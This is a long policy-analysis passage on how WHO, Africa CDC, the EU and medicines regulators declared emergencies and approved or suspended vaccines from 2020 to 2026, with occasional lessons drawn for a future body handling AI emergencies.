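In May 2022 mpox, then called monkeypox, began spreading in countries where it had been rare. On 23 June the Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC, and Tedros accepted its advice, according to the *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. By Tedros's count, eleven members opposed a declaration and three supported one.

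He reconvened the committee on 21 July. Reported cases had risen from 3,040 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75, with five deaths. This time nine members opposed declaring a PHEIC and six supported it, but he declared one two days later. WHO's *Second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) sets out each side's views.

Supporters of a declaration argued that the outbreak met all the criteria in the regulations. Cases were rising in more and more countries, the true number was probably higher, and nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. They expected a declaration to bring money and political attention. Some also saw a moral duty to act, since the people most affected outside Africa belonged to the community that HIV had struck first.

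The opponents pointed out that WHO's assessment of the global risk, "moderate", had not changed since June. The disease was rarely severe, 12 countries in Europe and the Americas had most of the cases, and cases in some of those countries showed early signs of levelling off. Almost all patients were men who have sex with men, so health services could focus on that group. Declaring a PHEIC might increase stigma, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and create demand for scarce vaccine among people who did not need it. The opponents also thought WHO's warnings since May were already working.

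Much of the disagreement was thus about whether a declaration would help. The definition of a PHEIC does not depend on whether it would help, and by that definition the supporters of a declaration had the better case. But a committee that ignored how its advice would affect patients would be hard to defend.

Tedros explained his decision at a press conference (WHO, 2022). The Director-General must consider the committee's advice along with four other things: the information from countries, the criteria in the regulations, the scientific evidence, and the risks of international spread, interference with traffic and harm to health. He said that the evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns, and he counted this as a reason to act. He said he had acted "as a tie-breaker" because he saw no consensus. Mike Ryan, who ran the Health Emergencies Programme, added that Tedros was not going against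 the committee, because it had not agreed on any advice.

Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it, so the committee was not tied, and Tedros himself acknowledged that the opponents had a simple majority. His stronger argument was that the committee gives advice and does not vote. A journalist at the press conference noted that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC without the committee's recommendation. Directors-General had held this power since 2005, but none used it until Tedros faced rising cases and a divided committee.

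WHO had also changed how it handled advisers since 2009. Staff asked every member present about conflicts of interest and found none, and WHO published both sides' arguments on the day of the decision. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the Director-General had good reasons for siding with the minority. The PHEIC ended on 11 May 2023, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*. Cases had fallen sharply by then, but the fall does not show who was right, because vaccination, changes in behaviour and growing immunity all probably contributed.

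### Mpox 2024: two bodies, two alarms

Another strain of mpox spread through the eastern DRC from late 2023 and reached Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda in summer 2024. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared its first public health emergency of continental security. WHO's committee met the next day and advised a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one within hours. By then the DRC had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year.

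Africa CDC declared its emergency one day before WHO, but WHO had already called its meeting by then, so the lead is little evidence of which body was quicker. A regional power to declare emergencies is still useful because a regional body can act when an emergency is serious for its own members but does not yet clearly threaten the rest of the world. Its declaration also makes it more noticeable when a global body has said nothing. The drawback is that governments may receive two sets of advice.

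The order reversed in 2026, when Africa CDC declared an Ebola emergency on 18 May, a day after WHO, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security*. Africa CDC acted on its own expert group's recommendation, under an article of its statute that lets it coordinate and support member states in health emergencies.

### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

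After COVID-19, governments spent two years renegotiating the regulations. The talks nearly collapsed over money, fairness and compliance, but on 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a much reduced set of amendments by consensus. They took effect on 19 September 2025.

The main change to the alarm is a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". The text that the Council of the EU published defines this as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that spreads widely to and within several states, overwhelms health systems, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require rapid, fair and better coordinated action by whole governments and societies. A high risk is enough to meet any of the first three conditions, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up.

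The same official decides on the new level by the same procedure, and WHO's recommendations remain advice. The new level is above the PHEIC and addresses the complaint that governments ignored the COVID-19 PHEIC until WHO said "pandemic". Governments did not add a level below the PHEIC, which some members of the 2020 committee had wanted and the Stocking panel had asked for.

Amendments to the regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time. WHO notified governments of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024, giving them ten months to decide. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Its health secretary and secretary of state argued that vague new language would expand WHO's authority at the expense of American sovereignty.

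The amendments don't let WHO order governments to do anything, so the text gives the objection little support. The objection is stronger in practice, because a declaration with no legal force can still help a government justify restricting its citizens. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, points to research showing that governments cited the COVID-19 PHEIC in decrees imposing such restrictions, and that courts considered it when reviewing those decrees.

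President Trump had already ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO lost its largest contributor and, according to Völkerrechtsblog, reduced or cut programmes, including some in the DRC and Uganda. The US government had separately cancelled about 80 per cent of its aid agency's global health awards, ending the work of thousands of community health workers who had spotted outbreaks early. American officials learned of the next Ebola epidemic only after it had crossed a border.

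### Ebola 2026: a declaration before the committee met

WHO received an alert on 5 May 2026 about an unknown and often fatal illness in Ituri, a province in the north-eastern DRC. Four health workers had died there within four days. WHO (2026) reported that the first known patient had fallen ill on 24 April. A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, and all were negative. The kit cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the usual Ebola virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa ran a different test and confirmed Ebola disease on 15 May. Standard tests for AI models could fail in the same way if they check only for dangers their designers already know about.

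Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May, two days after the confirmation and 12 days after the alert. Only ten cases had been confirmed by then, two of them in Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive, and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours. Clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across Ituri. WHO inferred from these signs that the outbreak was probably much larger than the confirmed cases suggested. It treated missing information as part of the danger, whereas committee members in January 2020 had treated it as a reason to wait.

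Speed led to one visible mistake. The first version of the statement reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test was negative. WHO corrected the text the same day and printed both versions of the sentence.

No Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, although the 2005 regulations had always allowed it. Under Article 12, if the Director-General and the affected state agree that an event is a PHEIC, the committee's views are needed only on the temporary recommendations. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries, who cooperated. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) contains the recommendations he issued on 22 May.

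The fast route therefore depends on the state's consent. If the state objects, the Director-General has to wait up to 48 hours for an agreement before taking the question to the committee. Two days is a short delay in an epidemic but a long one after the release of an open-weight model. The developer's own government may well defend such a release.

Other governments again went further than WHO, which had said that no country should close its borders. Within days the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. Völkerrechtsblog argues that such blanket bans are hard to reconcile with the regulations' proportionality requirement and discourage honest reporting.

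The early alarm did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November the DRC had counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 has been larger. Fighting kept health workers out of many areas, no approved vaccine or treatment existed, and the virus had a three-week head start. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before the report, 452 died outside treatment centres. The PHEIC may have made the outcome less bad, but it could not supply a vaccine or make the roads safe.

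Tedros decided in May, and again after the committee's August meeting, that the event was not a pandemic emergency, the new top level (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). He renewed the PHEIC on 18 November.

### When emergency powers end and when they stay

WHO has few powers of compulsion, but scholars worry about international bodies that gain authority in a crisis. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied six cases from WHO, the EU and the UN Security Council in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). Some bodies kept their new powers (a "ratchet"), while opponents forced others to give them up or accept limits (a "rollback"). He argues that the outcome depends mainly on who wins the public argument over whether the measures were proportionate, meaning necessary and no harsher than the danger required.

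During SARS in 2003, WHO warned travellers away from cities such as Toronto and used reports from unofficial sources, although its rules at the time gave it no clear authority to do either. Most governments thought it had acted well, and they wrote similar powers into the 2005 International Health Regulations. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO's critics were more persuasive. In 2013 WHO replaced its six-phase scale with looser guidance and told governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

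The rival explanation is that powerful states decide, whatever the quality of the arguments. Kreuder-Sonnen finds that it fits his cases less well. But he has only six cases, and it is easier to say who won an argument once the outcome is known. The American exit also fits the rival explanation better. The United States could refuse the 2024 amendments, leave and withdraw its funding, even though it did not persuade other governments to drop them.

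J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, took up the same problem in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), after an emergency in which WHO had acted too late. Accountability also has to cover a failure to act, because limits that only prevent an official from doing too much would not have helped anyone in Guinea in June 2014. The prospect of another hostile review may have made the delay worse.

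Expiry dates are a weak check on emergency measures if the same official can keep renewing them. WHO declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, and it was still in force in 2025. Temporary recommendations are supposed to end by the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, but successive Directors-General repeatedly extended them past that limit on the advice of a committee that met every few months. Each extension was defensible because polio was still crossing borders. The expiry dates prompted regular reviews but did not limit how long the measures could last. An AI body that wanted a real limit would have to give the renewal decision to someone else.

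Courts can do more when a measure targets particular people. People on the Security Council's list of suspected terrorists, another of Kreuder-Sonnen's cases, at first had no access to independent review. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measures against one of them, largely because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. But court cases take years, so they can correct an emergency power only long after it is first used.

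The committee's meeting in May 2026 suggests a quicker form of review, in which an official acts first and experts examine the decision within two days. This would be a stronger check if the official did not also choose the experts, and it works only after a declaration. An affected state may ask WHO to end a PHEIC, but under the regulations no government or group of governments can make the Director-General convene the first meeting.

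## How EU governments shared warnings and supplies in early 2020, and what was changed

EU governments had closer arrangements for health emergencies than WHO members did as a whole. They shared an alert network, a committee of health officials and an agency that assessed outbreaks. Yet when Italy asked the other member states for protective equipment on 26 February 2020, none offered any.

### Who did what

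National governments run health policy in the EU, and EU institutions may only support and coordinate them. *The EU's initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19* (2021), a review by the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, describes how a 2013 decision divided that supporting work.

The Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) is a computer network on which national health authorities and EU officials post alerts and share information about them. The Commission chairs the Health Security Committee, which has one representative from each member state. Health ministers asked for the committee in 2001, and it remained an informal group until 2013. In 2020 its members could compare plans and discuss measures but could not order them.

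The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an agency in Stockholm founded after SARS, assesses how dangerous an outbreak is. It offers governments "options for response" but cannot give them instructions.

The Council, where ministers of the member states meet, has the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) for crises that involve more than health ministries. The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency usually chooses between three modes. In monitoring mode, officials share existing reports on a web platform. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also write joint reports on the situation. In full mode, the presidency calls crisis meetings with the affected governments and EU institutions to look for gaps and draft measures (EU Neighbours, 2020). None of the modes creates new legal powers, so ministers must still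 adopt the measures under their ordinary rules.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | The Commission opens an alert on the EWRS, and ECDC rates the virus's chance of reaching the EU as low |
| 17 January | The Health Security Committee holds its first call on the virus |
| 24 January | France confirms the EU's first case |
| 28 January | Croatia, which holds the presidency, activates the IPCR in information-sharing mode |
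| 31 January | ECDC moves to the highest level of its own emergency plan |
| 13 February | Health ministers meet, 17 days after Italy requested a meeting |
| 14 February | ECDC still rates the risk to people in the EU as low |
| 26 February | Italy asks for protective equipment |
| 2 March | Croatia moves the IPCR to full mode |
| 3 and 4 March | France requisitions all masks, and Germany bans exports of protective equipment |
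| 12 March | ECDC calls for "immediate targeted action" |
| 15 March | The Commission introduces EU-level export controls |

INGSA's *28 January 2020*, an entry in a database of government responses, describes the first activation as a way to speed up political decisions. But only full mode provides crisis meetings, and Croatia did not call them until 34 days later. By then Italy's request had gone unanswered for five days. France requisitioned its own masks the next day.

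### Information that led to little action

Only 12 of the 27 member states, plus the UK, joined the Health Security Committee's first call, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Crisis at the commission* (2020), which draws on meeting records and interviews. Italy's representative had not seen the email inviting him. Those who took part could not agree on what to recommend at borders. The committee then met about once a week, usually for an hour with around 100 people on the line. Governments had to tell the committee about new measures beforehand, but some did so only afterwards, despite several reminders from the Commission.

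On 27 January governments told the committee that they were well prepared, and none asked for more protective equipment, but their stores were low. France had held 1.7 billion masks in 2011 and by then had 117 million. Belgium had ordered the destruction of 38 million in 2017 and never replaced them. Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, said in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2020) that the Commission had kept asking for figures on stockpiles and intensive care and, to his knowledge, never received them in full. An AI body that asks governments or companies whether they are ready may get equally confident answers, and would learn more by testing their readiness.

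The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) found that ECDC underestimated the virus for several weeks, as most national disease agencies did. On 14 February, ECDC rated the risk as "currently low", two weeks after it had put its own staff on the highest level of alert. The rating and the alert level measure different things, but a minister who read only the rating had little reason to buy masks. A rating of present risk is a poor guide to purchases that take months to arrive. ECDC had also advised governments in late January to strengthen their hospitals and intensive care units. Its director, Andrea Ammon, later said governments had underestimated how fast cases would rise.

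In one case closer coordination made detection worse. Italy had at first told doctors to test any patient whose illness took an unusual course, regardless of travel history. On 27 January it adopted the narrower international rule, which limited tests to people with symptoms who had been to China or had contact with a known case. On 20 February Annalisa Malara, a doctor in the small town of Codogno, broke that rule by testing a 38-year-old man. His positive result revealed an outbreak already too large for proper contact tracing. A shared definition makes figures comparable, but if it is too narrow, every country that uses it will miss the same cases.

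ECDC's emergency plan let an emergency manager make decisions alone, but the European Court of Auditors found that in practice the manager often had to consult the whole management team, even on operational matters. It also found that eleven people held the post in two and a half years. ECDC's guidance on face masks and contact tracing came out only in April and May 2020, after several governments had written their own. Most of the national experts whom the auditors interviewed found ECDC's advice very useful, especially for countries with few scientists of their own, but the auditors concluded that it did not lead to a coordinated EU response.

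### Italy's unanswered request

Italy sent its request through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, the EU's system for mutual help in disasters. A government tells the Commission what it needs, and the Commission passes the request to other governments, which may offer help. By 26 February, 11 people in Italy had died and intensive care units were nearly overrun. Italy's ambassador to the EU complained publicly that no EU country had responded, according to an article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories. China offered to sell Italy two million masks and 1,000 ventilators.

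Lenarčič blamed "a lack of equipment" more than a lack of solidarity, and on 18 February a German expert had indeed told ECDC's advisory forum that the market for protective equipment was "empty". But governments also sent 56 tonnes of supplies to China that month. The last 25 tonnes left Vienna on 23 February, five days after the German warning and three days before Italy's request. The donations were easier to defend when ministers discussed them on 13 February, since China then had more than 46,000 cases and the rest of the world fewer than 500. The Commission argued that it was best to contain an epidemic at its source.

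The export bans are stronger evidence of unwillingness. Fifteen member states restricted the movement of equipment or medicines within the EU during the outbreak, and border officials stopped lorries carrying masks and gowns. One government restricted 1,324 products, including paracetamol. The Health Security Committee did not discuss the bans, because it had little time and its members considered them a political matter. The European Court of Auditors noted that 80 countries worldwide restricted exports of medical supplies, and that only 13 had told the World Trade Organization by April.

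Joint buying was too slow to fill the gap. The Commission proposed it in mid-January, but governments showed little interest. In February they missed several deadlines and took two weeks to say what they needed. By 12 March the first tender had failed to produce a supplier, and the first masks didn't arrive until 8 June. By the end of June, member states had ordered 5.5 million masks through the scheme, while one government had ordered 3.4 billion on its own.

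The Commission also began a common stockpile on 19 March, under a disaster reserve called rescEU. A host country buys and stores the goods. The Commission pays the full cost and decides who receives them, in consultation with the host and the countries asking for help. The stockpile had delivered 370,000 masks by 30 June. By some estimates Europe needed 10 million a day in April, so that was less than an hour's supply. Italy later received some direct help, including doctors and nurses from Romania and Norway, The Parliament Magazine reported.

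### What Regulation 2022/2371 changed

On 26 December 2022, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* replaced the 2013 decision. It covers serious health threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin that may cross borders between member states.

The procedure starts with an alert on the EWRS. A national authority or the Commission must post one if an event is unusual, may cause serious illness or death, may grow quickly, or may exceed what one country can handle. The event must also be likely to affect more than one member state and to need a coordinated response. Article 19 sets these conditions but no deadline in hours. A government that notifies WHO of a possible international emergency must alert the EWRS at the same time, so WHO's 24-hour limit applies indirectly to the most serious events. The alert should include any shortages, any requests for help and the measures the government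 intends to take, information the Commission lacked in February 2020.

The next step is a risk assessment, which governments normally see 24 hours before the public. ECDC assesses infectious diseases and threats of unknown origin, while other agencies cover medicines, food, chemicals, the environment and drugs. The EU police agency, Europol, contributes if terrorists or criminals may be responsible. If a threat falls outside every agency's remit, the Commission must arrange an assessment itself. An AI body would need a similar fallback, because the first reports of an incident may not show whether it concerns hacking, biology or a fault in the model.

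Governments then coordinate their responses in the Health Security Committee. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it can adopt guidance by a two-thirds majority, and members who disagree may attach their reasons. A government must consult the others before it introduces or ends a public health measure. If the matter is too urgent, it may act first but must then inform them promptly. The Commission can also recommend temporary measures in all member states. The committee's guidance and the Commission's recommendations are non-binding.

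Finally, the Commission can recognise a public health emergency at Union level. It may consult an advisory committee of independent experts it has chosen, and it must tell WHO of its plan, but it need not wait for WHO to declare a PHEIC. A committee of national representatives must normally approve the decision first. In urgent cases the Commission can put the decision into effect at once, but under the EU's general rules for such acts it must submit the decision to the national committee within 14 days and repeal it if the committee votes against it. An urgent decision lasts six months at most. The national committee is a stronger check than WHO's Director-General faces, because governments choose its members.

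Recognition of a public health emergency at EU level allows special measures for medicines and medical devices and more flexible ways to develop, buy and distribute medical supplies. ECDC can also send outbreak teams from a new EU Health Task Force. Recognition also lets the Council activate separate emergency purchasing powers under Article 122, which covers emergency economic measures. Recognition does not let the Commission take masks from one member state and give them to another.

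### Whether the reform would have helped Italy

Most of the new procedure would have made little difference in early 2020. The Commission posted an alert on 9 January anyway, and ECDC would still have rated the risk as low. Majority voting would not have helped on the first committee call, because it requires two-thirds of the 27 members, or 18, and only 12 took part. France and Germany could still have banned exports without consulting anyone by citing urgency. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking the duty to consult, but the case would probably outlast the shortage. Governments can still refuse one another's requests for help.

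The European Union's new rules could help more with earlier preparation. Governments must report on their plans every three years, including how they store medical supplies. ECDC checks the plans, and a government that rejects its advice has to explain why. The Commission must also organise stress tests and exercises with member states, which could reveal shortages before a crisis if they include a count of actual stocks. In 2018 ECDC gave governments a tool for assessing their own readiness, but it never followed up to find out how many used it. The new rules let governments withhold information if they think disclosure would harm their essential security interests. That exception would matter far more in an AI emergency, where much of the evidence might come from intelligence services.

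Countries that join a joint purchase now agree, under an exclusivity clause, not to negotiate separately for the same product. This would have reduced the competition of February and March 2020, when governments contacted Chinese manufacturers on their own while the joint tender was looking for a supplier. Participation remains voluntary, however, and a government that thinks it can buy faster alone has a reason to stay out.

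Evaluations so far cover staff and plans more than performance. ECDC received 73 additional posts and adopted a new emergency plan in September 2023 that allows for a long pandemic. The European Commission's *State of Health Preparedness Report 2023* (2023) mainly lists what EU institutions have set up. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors judged it too early to tell whether the changes were enough. It also warned that a new Commission department for medical supplies, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), overlapped with ECDC and the EU medicines regulator, and asked the Commission to clarify their roles by 2026. No outbreak since the reform has left every government short of supplies at once, so it is not known whether governments would now share them.

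The reform therefore did more to fix the lack of information than the unwillingness to share. The two problems are connected, because a government that admits to having spare masks can expect requests for them. From April 2020, a temporary Commission office surveyed governments about their needs for medical equipment, but many took part only if their answers were anonymous and confidential. The results therefore showed the total shortage across the EU but not which countries had equipment to spare.

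The common stockpile most directly addresses governments' unwillingness to share supplies, because none of them has to give up national stock after the crisis begins. Some help in an AI emergency would be easier to share than masks, since a government can pass on a software patch and still use it. Security specialists would be harder to share. If the same attack threatened every country's hospitals, each government would want to keep its own experts at home, and an international body could count only on those it already employed or had under contract.

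## Fast approval and fast suspension of vaccines: the EU medicines regulator and WHO

EU governments could block mask exports to one another in 2020, but they had long since agreed to approve vaccines together. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a new vaccine, and the European Commission then authorises its sale in every member state. EMA reviewed the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine in 76 days, when the usual limit is 210. Three months later, its safety committee took about a week to examine reports of blood clots in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Before it finished, the EU's four largest countries had suspended that vaccine on their own, and governments still disagreed about it after EMA reported its conclusion.

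### How EMA shortened the review

A company normally applies for approval once it has finished its trials. Two teams from different national agencies assess the data separately, the other national agencies comment, and the company answers three rounds of questions. *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines* gives a limit of 210 days, or 150 for an urgently needed medicine, not counting the time the company takes to answer.

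In March 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) convened a task force of experts from its committees and the national agencies. EMA's *Mandate, objectives and rules of procedure* (2020) put the task force under the direction of the human medicines committee, on which every member state has a seat. The task force confirmed which vaccines were eligible for faster review and discussed the draft assessments, but only the committee could recommend a vaccine. A small group could therefore handle the urgent work while the member states' experts still decided which vaccines to recommend.

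Most of the time saved came from rolling review, in which reviewers assess each set of data as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application. *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* notes that neither EU nor US regulations mentioned the method, and that both regulators introduced it through non-binding guidelines. Its main drawback is that reviewers may spend weeks on a vaccine that later fails its trial.

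EU law already provided for conditional marketing authorisation, which can be granted on less complete data than a normal authorisation requires. The human medicines committee must find that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, that it meets an unmet medical need, and that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data. It must also find that the benefit of making the medicine available immediately outweighs the risk of the data being incomplete. The authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed.

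### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, October to December 2020

The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) lists the steps in the review of BioNTech's vaccine. The task force confirmed on 24 July 2020 that the vaccine was eligible for rolling review, and on 25 September it agreed to start the review. BioNTech submitted its laboratory and animal data on 5 October, and the review began the next day. The committee adopted a first interim opinion on 6 November, by a 24-hour written procedure.

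That same day BioNTech sent in data on how it made the vaccine and checked its quality. The committee adopted a second interim opinion on 30 November, the day the company formally applied, so the reviewers had already reviewed much of the evidence before the ordinary procedure started. The committee recommended the vaccine three weeks later, on 21 December. The Commission authorised it within hours, with the member states' endorsement, according to the European Commission (2020).

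The trial results were unusually clear. About 44,000 people took part, and half received a dummy injection. Among those with no sign of earlier infection, eight vaccinated people and 162 of the others fell ill with COVID-19. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA recommends first COVID-19 vaccine for authorisation in the EU* (2020) gives this as a 95 per cent reduction.

EMA knew less about the product that people would receive. The trial had used vaccine from one manufacturing process, while the batches for sale came from another and contained somewhat more broken strands of messenger RNA, the active ingredient. The reviewers judged the danger low because the dose was tiny and the trial batches had contained such fragments too. They still required BioNTech to finish analysing the product by July 2021, with interim reports in March, and to deliver the final trial report by December 2023. Companies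 also had to submit monthly safety reports. A concession that let BioNTech rely on quality tests done outside the EU expired on 31 August 2021.

*EMA gives green light to BioNTech / Pfizer vaccine*, from IamExpat, a news site for foreigners in Germany, claims that political pressure brought the decision forward by eight days. EMA's list of steps shows that the experts on biological medicines met three times in the last week before the decision, and that EMA received the results of its factory inspections only on 15 December, but it does not show that the reviewers skipped anything. Pressure could have affected how many open questions the committee was willing to postpone. The committee published those questions with their deadlines, so outsiders could check whether the company met them.

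The committee reviewed the evidence again the following autumn. *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* records that EMA recommended renewal on 14 October 2021. The vaccine moved to a standard authorisation a year later.

### The British and American routes

| Authority | Date | What it granted | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK medicines regulator | 2 December 2020 | Temporary supply, batch by batch | Until the regulator withdraws it or grants full authorisation |
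| US Food and Drug Administration | 11 December 2020 | Emergency use of an unapproved product | Until the emergency declaration ends or the agency revokes it |
| European Commission | 21 December 2020 | Conditional authorisation of all batches | One year, renewable |
| WHO | 31 December 2020 | Emergency listing, with no legal force in any country | 12 months, with a reassessment |

Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine nine days before the United States and 19 days before the EU, although it was still under EU medicines rules until the end of December 2020. It used an exception in those rules that lets a national regulator permit temporary supply when public health requires it, as the UK government's *COVID-19 vaccine authorised by medicines regulator* explains. EU members had the same exception but chose to wait for EMA. Hungary later used it, in early 2021, for Russian and Chinese vaccines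 that EMA had not approved.

The British permission was narrower than the European one. It covered a single batch at first, and the UK regulator, the MHRA, had to clear each later batch separately (Mezher, 2020, *MHRA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine as FDA, EMA set more conservative timeline*). The MHRA's *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech (Regulation 174)* (2020) also required the companies to promptly hand over any new data on risks and benefits, even if no one had asked for it.

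Any early approval can weaken the trial behind it. Once the vaccine was approved, trial participants who had been given a placebo could ask which injection they had received and then get the real vaccine. Each one who switched shrank the comparison group and made it harder to measure how long protection lasted. One of the conditions addressed this problem, but the regulator could only require a final examination before these participants left the group.

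The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may authorise a product in an emergency if it "may be effective" and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This is a lower standard than full approval, but the FDA told companies that Covid vaccine trials should follow participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose (Krause and Gruber, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*). President Trump had often suggested that a vaccine would arrive before the election on 3 November. Pfizer and Moderna had begun their final trials only in late July, so the guidance made that unlikely, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. Because the FDA had published the guidance before anyone knew the trial results, officials could cite it when politicians wanted a faster decision.

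Pfizer's data met the requirement. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day, three weeks after the request (Mezher, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*, 2020). The authorisation had no renewal date and lasted until 27 August 2025, four years after the FDA had fully approved a version of the same vaccine. According to the FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025), the agency ended it because approved vaccines were available and immunity was widespread, not because of safety concerns. The EU's conditional authorisation, by contrast, would have lapsed after a year unless renewed.

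### WHO's Emergency Use Listing

Most countries have no regulator that could quickly check a trial of 44,000 people, and WHO's Emergency Use Listing is meant mainly for these countries. WHO developed the procedure in response to the West African Ebola epidemic. A PHEIC is one of the conditions for using it, so the Director-General's decision to declare one has a practical effect beyond advice. The manufacturer submits data in stages, as in a rolling review. According to *COVID-19 vaccine*, a review of vaccine development, the manufacturer must keep working towards full approval, and WHO reassesses the listing within 12 months.

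WHO cannot authorise a vaccine in any country, but its listing lets national regulators approve the vaccine faster by relying on WHO's assessment, and it allows UNICEF and WHO's regional office for the Americas to buy the vaccine for countries that need it (WHO (2020)). A small regulator can then concentrate on checking that the shipment is the listed product and deciding who should receive it first. WHO listed two versions of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 15 February 2021, and nine days later Ghana received the first doses from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

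A listing does not create supply, however, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had to be stored at about −70°C, so even Britain could at first deliver it only from hospitals. When many countries rely on one assessment, an error in it also affects all of them at once.

An AI body could similarly share technical findings without having power over any company. Few governments can test an advanced model themselves, and the others could use these findings to make decisions under their own laws.

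### The AstraZeneca suspensions

EMA recommended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 29 January 2021. On 7 March Austria stopped using one batch after a vaccinated woman died, and on 11 March Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine entirely. EMA said the same day that the benefits still outweighed the risks and that vaccination could continue during its investigation. Ireland and the Netherlands still suspended it on 14 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same the next day.

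Not all the countries that stopped last acted on new evidence of their own. Germany had found seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people. But Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, told La Repubblica that Italy's suspension was a political choice, made because Germany, France and others had stopped. Ministers have a reason to follow other countries, because one who continues alone will get all the blame for the next death.

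EMA's safety committee announced its conclusion on the AstraZeneca vaccine on 18 March, after an all-day meeting that overran (Oakes, 2021, *EMA judges AstraZeneca vaccine safe after blood clot investigation*). About 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine by 16 March. The committee had reviewed seven cases of clots in multiple blood vessels and 18 of clots in the veins that drain the brain, according to the copy of its statement in the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). These 25 cases amount to one per 800,000 people vaccinated.

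Clots in general were no more common among vaccinated people than in the rest of the population, but the rare kinds were more common. EMA would have expected one or two cases of the brain clots in people under 50 in the two weeks after vaccination, and doctors had reported 12. The committee concluded that a link was possible but not proven, that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and that the product information should carry a warning.

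No trial of the usual size would have revealed this. If 22,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 7,000. Regulators find rarer effects only once millions of people have had the vaccine, so they attach monitoring duties to early approvals.

EMA also arranged for outside experts to meet on 29 March and promised an updated recommendation at the committee's meeting of 6 to 9 April. By 22 March its database held 62 cases of the brain clots and 24 of clots in the veins of the abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people, according to the EMA text that Spanish News Today reprinted. Some of the increase probably came from publicity, because most cases reached EMA through voluntary reports and doctors now knew what to look for. On 7 April the committee decided that these clots should be listed as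 a very rare side effect and again found that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

Governments still made different decisions. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination on 19 March, but France restricted the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany soon set its own minimum age of 60. Denmark never resumed and dropped the vaccine from its programme on 14 April. Norway did the same in May. An EU authorisation allows a company to sell a vaccine but does not oblige any government to use it.

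Much of this divergence was reasonable. EMA was judging whether the vaccine did more good than harm overall, and its review had not identified age or any other specific risk factor (European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*). Governments had to decide who should get which vaccine. Denmark had few infections, had already vaccinated most of its frailest people, and had other vaccines on the way, so it gave up less by stopping than a country in a large wave would have. EMA published estimates by age and infection rate only on 23 April. If it had done so in March, the public might have seen more easily that governments were weighing the same facts differently.

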